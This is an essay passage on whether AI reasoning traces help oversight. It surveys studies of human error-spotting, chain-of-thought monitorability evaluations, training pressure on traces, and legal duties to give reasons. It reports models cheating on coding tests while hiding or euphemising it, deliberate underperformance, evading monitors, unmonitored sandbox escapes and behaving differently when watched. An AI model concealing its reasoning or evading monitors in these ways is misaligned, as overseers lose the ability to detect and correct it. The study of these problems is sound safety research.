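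People who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who read error-free reasoning. Their agreement averaged 4.08 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for error-free reasoning and 3.30 for people who caught an error. Park and colleagues don't claim to know whether finding a flaw made people doubt the verdict or whether people who already disliked the verdict looked harder for flaws.

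They also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. People flagged errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning contained words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% when the tone was neutral, and 40.5% when it contained phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". These averages seem to include reasoning that had no errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The effect was largest when the error was a missing step. A confident tone barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the model.

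Everyone in this experiment saw the reasoning, so the results can't show whether people would have done worse without it. The researchers also asked participants directly whether there was an error. People who use a chatbot at work usually aren't asked that, and may catch fewer errors.

### Easy problems with short solutions

Readers do much better when they can check each step themselves. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how well fifty people found errors planted in GPT-5's solutions to short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. The solutions appeared in six formats, and most had only three or four steps. With ordinary step-by-step text, people named the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they named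 the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Even so, slightly more people chose the planned format as their favourite.

With so few participants, the difference in false alarms is probably only about three judgements, though the difference in finding the faulty step is much larger. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they may already have known the solution by the third or fourth.

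Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got a different result for structured formats in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 university students to check solutions to school mathematics problems, shown either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with the best interactive format, a diagram that linked the steps with arrows and let students go through them one at a time. They took about a minute per solution with both plain text and the diagram.

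However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Students' accuracy in naming the faulty step is better evidence, because the step is harder to guess. It rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the diagram. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how often students call a correct solution wrong.

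Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had 80 people judge four solutions to similar problems, two of which the model had got wrong on its own. People who read ordinary reasoning judged 68% of the solutions correctly. Others read a version in which each step contained everything needed to check it and linked to the steps it relied on. They judged 62% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated this version more useful and easier to use, although it was about three times as long.

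Both groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not by much given that most participants could probably have solved the problems themselves. A short solution may take little effort to check, but people still have to make that effort. The participants in these studies also knew they were supposed to look for errors.

### Making readers check

Designers can try to make checking easier, for example by showing sources, or they can make it harder to accept an answer without checking. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, cited in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

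Sources take time to read, though. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with the full article took about 20 seconds longer per answer than people with the AI explanation, which would add 34 minutes for someone checking 100 answers. People given the three passages instead of the full article saved some of this time and caught at least as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers. People seemed to judge answers that summarised several parts of an article more accurately when they had the whole article.

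Making people more suspicious of a model doesn't always make them edit its text more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers to edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. Their interface split the model's answers into separate claims, matched each claim to evidence in the papers, and marked those without support. Participants trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they didn't change its text more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think participants relied on the text to avoid a demanding task. The limited time and cluttered interface may also have contributed.

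The second approach is called cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), it comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first. With an AI adviser, a person might have to write down an answer before seeing the AI's. This gives them something to compare the AI's answer with and prevents it from shaping their first impression.

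In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to think in such ways reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective methods the most frustrating or complicated. Forcing also doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

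Another option is to use the AI without showing people its answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, and their results showed no such imbalance. But on the questions the AI had got right, they were 25.1 points less accurate than people who had seen its two answers.

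### Outside the laboratory

People who use chatbots every day aren't paid to look for mistakes, and using a chatbot may make them check less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less, and did worse, when they had access to AI.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how users replied to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained a claim or recommendation they could have checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time, and otherwise carried on without visibly questioning it. The records include only what people typed, so some users who carried on may have checked the answer elsewhere. The records also don't show whether the users who objected were right.

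Most answers gave users little to check. Phrases such as "research shows" or "experts say" appeared in about 31.9% of the answers, though the program that detected them was often mistaken. Only 1.33% contained a web address. Reasoning traces had no consistent relationship to users' replies. In one of the two collections of conversations, answers with a trace were more strongly associated with users disputing a claim than with users asking for support, and in the other the reverse was true.

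## Whether automated monitors that read reasoning find more

People rarely question a chatbot's answers, and nobody has time to read every reasoning trace it writes, but a developer can have another model read them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes automated monitors that check everything GPT-6 Astra does with software tools, both inside the company and for its customers. The monitors read the model's reasoning trace as well as its actions. If the fourth premise holds for them, they should catch more than they would from the actions alone.

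The UK government's AI Security Institute wants monitors to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved (*Technical primer*, 2026). Most of the research comparing reasoning traces with actions concerns misconduct and hidden influences rather than honest mistakes, and a monitor that is good at detecting one kind of problem may be poor at detecting the other. The monitors that checked physics solutions, for instance, all had the trace, but a false reference answer still led them to dismiss errors they had already found.

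### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in which one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. They fall into three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
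- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions. Experts list them, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict some feature of the result that researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

Suppose a patient describes the symptoms of a cold but adds that it feels like flu, and the model answers that it is flu. A monitor that reads only the answer can't tell whether the patient's opinion changed it, but one that also reads the reasoning might, if the model wrote there that the patient is probably right.

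OpenAI scores the results with a figure called g-mean², which Xiong and colleagues also used. It is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. For a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%,

g-mean² = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Balanced accuracy would give both 0.5. Multiplying sensitivity by specificity also penalises monitors that are much better on one than the other. A monitor with 100% sensitivity and 40% specificity scores 0.40, while one with 70% for both scores 0.49, although both average 70%.

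A monitor with a high score can still be impractical to use. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 runs, a monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and passes 99% of the clean runs has a g-mean² of 0.89, but about 1,000 of its 1,009 flags are false alarms.

In intervention tests, some answers would have been the same without the intervention. Researchers therefore run each problem 30 times with it and 30 times without it, and estimate its effect from the difference.

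*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected a flaw in OpenAI's original version of this calculation, which kept every problem where the change appeared to have even a small effect. Even if a change does nothing, about half the problems will show a small effect by chance, and the monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that never existed. The new method uses 18 of every 30 runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to score the monitor.

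The correction removed an apparent decline in monitorability late in a training run, on a test of whether models deliberately give wrong answers. Guan and colleagues found that by then the model hardly ever gave wrong answers on purpose, so the monitor had been losing points for not detecting bad intentions in ordinary mistakes.

### What the trace added in 2025

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The main exception was a test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Traces revealed very little sycophancy, perhaps because a model can go along with the user's opinion without needing to write anything down.

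Longer traces were easier to monitor. OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it works before answering, and monitorability rose with effort. It also trained models of different sizes. A small model at high effort could match a large one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but this took more computing power and sometimes slightly reduced ability. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

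Developers can also learn more by questioning a model after it has answered. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning trace for the follow-up question. The reply itself helped less, so the models evidently disclosed less in their replies than in their traces.

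Better monitors found more, and so did monitors that spent longer on each case. When OpenAI tested this on its o4-mini model, the extra time helped more if the monitor could see the reasoning trace. This is encouraging for developers who want to use a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger, untrusted one, because they can give the weaker model more time.

### The fall in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, it reported a substantial fall in monitorability. It had evaluated GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In most of the evaluations, the models were not told to avoid detection.

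| What the monitor saw besides the prompt | GPT-6 Astra's average score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall came from shorter traces. GPT-6 Astra left out or played down the evidence that a monitor needed, and more often wrote an empty or nearly empty trace. On several tests, its long traces were about as revealing as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But customers choose a level of effort rather than a trace length, and at medium effort GPT-6 Astra's traces were much shorter than its predecessor's and it scored lower on almost every test.

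Extra length didn't help everywhere. A gap remained on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included the patient's opinion. GPT-6 Astra's answers shifted in response to the researchers' changes, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to those changes. These reasons look like the rationalisations seen in hint tests of earlier models.

When the model cheated on coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, it also used milder words than GPT-5.6 Sol. It often described the workaround as an ordinary way of dividing up code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor can miss a euphemism whether or not it is deliberate.

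The higher score for actions and outputs is partly good news. On the health questions, GPT-6 Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often, so a monitor needed the trace less. Other gains are less reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and GPT-6 Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. In another, the difference came largely from two cases in which the monitor misread GPT-5.6 Sol.

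So the trace's advantage over actions has shrunk from both directions, but across these evaluations, monitors that could read the trace still did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

### More thinking without writing

If a model can do more of its work without writing, its trace may reveal less. AISI measured this ability for OpenAI by making models answer mathematics competition problems immediately. It measured a problem's difficulty by the time a person would need to solve it, then estimated the difficulty at which each model got half the problems right. This was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra.

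Some of the problems may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. AISI's later figures are similar, though. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, says GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

These figures measure how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, which may differ from how much it does. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version of GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning switched off. Competition mathematics is a poor guide to how much a model could do unwritten in other work, such as quietly weakening a piece of software over several days. But together with the shorter and emptier traces, the results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is using at least some of its new ability to reason without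 writing it down.

AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors. Its reasoning was generally understandable, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning. Outsiders usually get a summary instead of the trace, and on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries that AISI should have received were missing. Where a summary was missing, a monitor outside OpenAI would have had only the model's actions to check.

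### Why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to shorter, less informative traces from a model that has less need to put its reasoning into words and is less likely to do so. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), adds that models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and communication with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to keep the trace as a private workspace.

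GPT-6 Astra also has much more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its trace. Researchers test this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lower-case letters. For traces of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this kind of control could in principle keep incriminating remarks out of its trace.

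Critics doubt that greater ability explains everything, since the jump in unwritten reasoning was well above the earlier trend. Many suspect the model's design, which reportedly lets it process the same text repeatedly before it writes anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that such designs can further increase how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. OpenAI's staff deny that design had much to do with the fall. The system card rules out design as a cause of the model's greater control over its trace, but not as a cause of the unwritten reasoning.

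Training may also have contributed. Unlike earlier models, GPT-6 Astra gained more control over its trace during reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward successful answers. OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the traces, and says it is still looking for the cause. Some critics also say that monitorability fell on tests where an honest trace about a destructive action would count against the model. If that is why it fell, the drop is worrying, but those tests may simply need little written reasoning.

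OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, supports parts of both accounts. It examined two warning signs, how much a model can do without a trace and how well it can control one. Two things increased unwritten reasoning:

- better prediction of text after the first stage of training, before the model learns to reason at length
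- some changes to the model's design

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give a model more control over its reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. Developers have worked to lower perplexity for as long as they have built language models. If lower perplexity reliably brings more unwritten reasoning, monitorability will tend to fall even at a company that never interferes with its models' reasoning traces or changes the models' design. draganover wants every leading developer to publish both figures for its models, as OpenAI has done, so that others can see how closely the two are linked.

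The results on reinforcement learning seem to conflict with OpenAI's earlier work, which examined two large training runs in 2025 and found that reinforcement learning raised monitorability at first and did not meaningfully reduce it. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warned that more training might change the result. The studies also measured different things, since a model may gain control over its trace without using that control to hide anything.

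It is unclear how well a model's control over its trace predicts monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models, using six of OpenAI's evaluations. The relationship varied with the evaluation and with what the models had to do to their traces, such as adding words or leaving them out. OpenAI calls its two warning signs imperfect. The GPT-6 Astra evaluations are better evidence of a decline, because they measured what monitors found.

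AISI has reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of several companies' models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though according to 凤凰网 they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

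### Which faults the trace reveals best

Reading a model's reasoning adds little when its actions alone show the misbehaviour. If a model deletes a company's backups without permission, a monitor can flag it from the command it ran. For this reason, OpenAI expects monitors that are given only actions to catch many kinds of severe misbehaviour.

The trace adds most when the same action could be innocent or not, depending on the reason for it. Wrong answers on a test of dangerous capabilities are one example. Another is a coding assistant that leaves a security check out of a safety tool, which it may have done by mistake or on purpose. The missing check can't show which, but a sentence in the trace might. A trace can therefore help even a monitor that reads outputs perfectly when the question is about motives, which Anwar and colleagues' model doesn't cover.

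A monitor can follow a trace that leaves out steps, as long as it can fill them in. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" while doing a long multiplication. The trace is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can do basic arithmetic can supply the missing step. If a patient's opinion swayed the model but the trace gives a different, sensible medical reason, the monitor can't work out that the opinion played a part.

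Developers therefore depend on the trace most when looking for deliberate underperformance, which is also where they have most reason to worry. When OpenAI and AISI told models to evade monitors, newer models generally succeeded more often than older ones, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming. Developers have some evidence that doesn't depend on the trace. For example, if a model fails easy chemistry questions but answers much harder ones correctly, they have reason to investigate even if it wrote no reasoning down.

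## How being watched or graded changes the reasoning that is shown

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI took away a model's reward during training whenever its reasoning trace contained a plan to cheat on a coding test. This penalty reduced mentions of cheating in the traces more than it reduced actual cheating.

Suppose a model can't pass a test honestly, passing earns 1 point, and mentioning cheating in its trace loses 1 point. The model gets 0 if it tries honestly and fails, 0 if it cheats and mentions it, and 1 if it cheats without mentioning it, so training favours cheating without mentioning it. Similarly, a pupil who lost marks for crossing out the sixes in 16/64 could avoid the penalty by learning to cancel properly or by doing the crossing-out on scrap paper.

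The fifth premise is that requiring reasoning doesn't spoil it, and Baker's result is evidence against that. But people who ask for reasoning may want it to be visible, want someone to read it, or want someone to reward or punish what it contains. A developer can separate these with a model. Storing traces and having a monitor read them doesn't change the model unless the monitor's verdicts are used to train it. Baker's team did use them in training, as a penalty. The three are harder to separate with people, because an employee whose manager reads a note will expect the manager to judge it.

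### Graders that saw the trace by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had mistakenly given reasoning traces to some of the programs that score their models in training.

Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had exposed reasoning traces to the scoring code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without writing or to keep a secret.

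In one test, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording. But the test can't detect whether a model has stopped writing down some of its reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep graders from seeing reasoning traces. With Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed the traces in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

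Redwood thinks that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have caught the 8% error, if they knew what to look for. The chance that none of 100 random episodes would be affected is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To catch the smaller error, Redwood suggests an automatic test that alters only the trace and checks whether the score changes.

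In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later disclosed that it hadn't, after it built a system to scan its past training runs and found graders that could read reasoning traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking were affected.

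OpenAI had two main reasons to think the grading had done little harm. Access to the trace made no easily measured difference to the scores graders gave, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

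Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. The remaining concern comes from the size of modern training runs. Graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. If that ordinary disagreement is around 3%, the comparison could miss an effect on 1% of scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, up to 1.5 billion of them (1% of 1.5%) could have come from attempts whose score depended on the trace.

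Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 per million attempts overall, and the graders marked it down only for those. It could learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed such remarks at about 3%. If it did, the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but developers would lose an early sign that the model had such goals.

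OpenAI also graded traces on purpose in several experiments. In all but one, it graded traces in more samples than it had for any of the affected released models. The features it examined, such as how confident the traces sounded, didn't change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those features, but suspects that rare admissions may disappear at a different rate.

The accidents are consistent with Baker's result. Baker's team penalized statements of bad intent, whereas these graders were scoring other things and happened to see the trace. The evidence so far suggests that a little untargeted grading does little measurable damage.

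### Pressure without a grader

Training can also change a trace that isn't itself graded. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network usually writes both the trace and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may make the trace look good too, even if no grader reads it. If the people who rate answers can see the traces, the traces may also influence their ratings, and therefore the reward model that developers train on those ratings.

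Redwood thinks this spillover may well matter more than the accidents. One of its researchers guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer. They sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which Anthropic does grade. New models may also pick up older models' guarded habits when developers train them on those models' text.

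Anthropic tries to keep its monitors out of training. When a monitor catches a model cheating, staff look for the cause, such as a faulty scoring rule, and fix it rather than penalise what the monitor flagged. Korbak and colleagues warn that, over many training runs, even this could favour reasoning traces that escape notice, because developers keep changing the training until the monitor stops flagging cheating.

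Anthropic tested how well its training monitor would hold up if a model could practise evading it. It gave Mythos Preview records of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked for versions that were harder to detect. With one attempt at each record, the model never got the monitor's detections below the level at which Anthropic would treat the cheating as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts, and a view of the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded for about 40% of the records. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor, but a company that did would be giving its models similar practice.

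### Models that know somebody is reading

A model might also disguise its reasoning simply because it has learned that someone reads it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested whether models could do this. It paired standard problems with instructions about the reasoning trace, such as avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence, to make more than 13,000 tasks. The 13 models tested followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

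Telling the models they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. The researchers also had a program search for prompts that would give models more control over their traces. It found some, but the gains mostly disappeared when the instruction changed. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their traces was unlikely to be a major risk for now, and described the test as an early warning.

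GPT-6 Astra has much greater control over its traces, so the March study's main result no longer holds for the newest models. The study also found that control fell as models reasoned for longer, and this still seems to hold, since recent models struggle with very long traces. In the study, reinforcement learning cut one small open model's control by more than a factor of ten, but GPT-6 Astra gained control at that stage.

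The March test measured only whether models could follow instructions, and OpenAI acknowledged that an ideal test would use models already pursuing bad goals of their own. 凤凰网 reports that AISI has found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. Reading a trace without grading it is therefore a less certain safeguard than it seemed in March, but there is still much less evidence against reading than against grading.

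### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

In October 1993, most members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that staff at the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, had kept transcripts of their private discussions. The staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts, and members came to assume that everything they said would be public after five years. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

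Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this surprise as a natural experiment. They analysed transcripts of 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, using a program that sorted the vocabulary into 40 topics to measure what each member talked about. After the change, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers.

The economy also changed over those years, which could have altered the discussion by itself. The researchers therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more. The results differed between the two main parts of a meeting:

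- In the first part, members present views of the economy that they have had weeks to prepare. Newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they prepared more.
- In the second part, Greenspan stated the policy he preferred and the others responded. Newer members spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

The second result fits Tetlock's finding that people shift towards an audience's views when they know them. This shift also makes errors harder to catch, because a colleague who doubts the chairman's argument but keeps quiet can't correct it.

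Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring whose topics other members went on to discuss. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about, and the researchers conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This is fairly good evidence that newer members brought more to the discussion, but influence over topics is an indirect measure and doesn't show that the committee chose interest rates any better. Comparing newer members with experienced ones would also miss any change that affected both equally.

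Members could have moved their frank conversations outside the meetings. Greenspan visited the Washington-based governors one by one beforehand. But these private talks probably don't explain the findings, because the results were stronger when the researchers looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, who had fewer chances to talk privately. Still, someone reading the transcripts might miss the conversation in which a governor changed their mind.

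Federal Reserve members knew that outsiders would read their transcripts in five years. That was apparently enough to change the reasoning they showed, even though nobody there was grading it, because those outsiders might influence a member's reputation or next job.

### Grading a separate explanation

One way to protect reasoning from the effects of being judged is to judge only a separate explanation written for readers. The Federal Reserve did roughly this before 1993, when committee members spoke in private and the public got minutes. Developers do it when they reward a model's answer and leave its reasoning trace ungraded. Readers then get a justification that may omit what decided the matter, and the trace still isn't completely protected, because rewarding the answer can also change the trace.

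Developers have good reason to protect visible reasoning, because monitors that see only actions are also missing more than they used to. 凤凰网 reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in simulated sandboxes, enclosures meant to limit what a model can do. In the weakest one, 45% of the model's attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and even that version refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs.

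Leaving the trace ungraded also gives up a useful way to train models. In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, feedback on each step worked better than feedback on the final answer at every amount of data tested. Even when each solution received only a single label, a reward model learned more from labels given by a model trained to judge steps than from labels based on checking the final answer.

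However, Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among as many as 500 finished solutions, and didn't train the model that wrote them to get higher scores. This method takes far more computing power per question, but it provides some of the benefit of judging steps without training the model to tailor its reasoning to the grader.

Rewarding individual steps may not encourage better reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared cutting traces short at steps that seemed made up with cutting them at similar but ordinary steps. Cuts at the suspect steps more often left the answer as good or better, which suggests that the model had often settled on an answer before writing them. A grader that scored each step could therefore reward fluent writing that contributed nothing to the answer.

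Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably grade traces if doing so made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a reward meant to avoid this loss of monitorability. It favours traces that reveal more about the model's own output, and it needs neither a monitor nor examples labelled as good or bad. They tested it on three models that had become harder to monitor, one through compressed reasoning, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. All three became easier to monitor.

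Their results are evidence against the claim that rewarding the trace always spoils it. The effect seems to depend on what the reward encourages. But a trace can reveal the output and still conceal the motive. If a manager's note praises a friend's interview answers, a reader can predict that the friend will get the job without learning that the friendship influenced the decision.

### Waiting, or choosing who reads

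Delaying publication is another way to reduce the pressure on members. The Federal Reserve waits five years, and at the time of Hansen and colleagues' study the European Central Bank planned to withhold its minutes for 30. But an outsider who finds a bad argument in a five-year-old transcript can't change the interest rate it led to, because by then the decision has already had its effect. Five years also wasn't long enough to prevent conformity. A longer delay might be, but members would have less reason to prepare if they expected nobody to read their words until they had retired.

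Instead, AI companies mostly keep raw traces to themselves. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about whether to show them to users. Users could spot and report problems, but embarrassing or legally risky traces would give companies a reason to train models to write safer-looking ones.

When a company keeps its reasoning traces secret, outsiders have to take its word for what they contain. Redwood thought OpenAI's account of its accidental grading looked very reasonable if readers gave the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if they suspected it of choosing evidence to reassure them. A company can reduce this problem by giving a few independent reviewers access. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft before publishing, and added answers to Redwood's most important questions when the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing. It still didn't disclose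 how much computing power it had used for reinforcement learning, which Redwood needed to judge whether 1.5% was a little grading or a lot.

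## Rules that require reasoning to be shown, their costs and the alternatives

Redwood could ask OpenAI how much computing power it had used, but couldn't make it answer. A law could, and some laws already require organisations to give reasons for decisions that software makes or influences. The rest of the fifth premise is that the benefits of such requirements outweigh the burdens. That depends on who has to show what to whom. An evaluator testing a model needs different information than a rejected borrower does, and providing it places a much greater burden on the developer.

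### People refused a loan or a job

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under the Act's regulation, "you failed to reach our qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. The regulation's official commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

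Many lenders add up points for each factor, which makes the reasons easy to find. One method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 76:

| Factor | Average points of people who just passed | This applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| Income | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 20 | 5 |

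The notice would list income first and then length of residence, but it needn't explain how either factor counted against the applicant. If the lender had recorded the applicant's income wrongly, the applicant could use the notice to find the mistake, but nobody could tell from it whether the lender was right to give income so much weight.

The duty to give reasons is harder to meet when a lender uses a language model to make decisions. The lender could ask the model why it turned somebody down, but the reply would be a justification given after the decision, and models can leave out real influences even when they write out their reasoning first. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, warned lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on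 that warning.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It held that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough, but that the company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine them and decide how much she may see.

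Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for affected people to have a decision explained when someone based it on a high-risk AI system's output. A rejected job applicant, for example, could ask the employer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing creditworthiness also count as high-risk.

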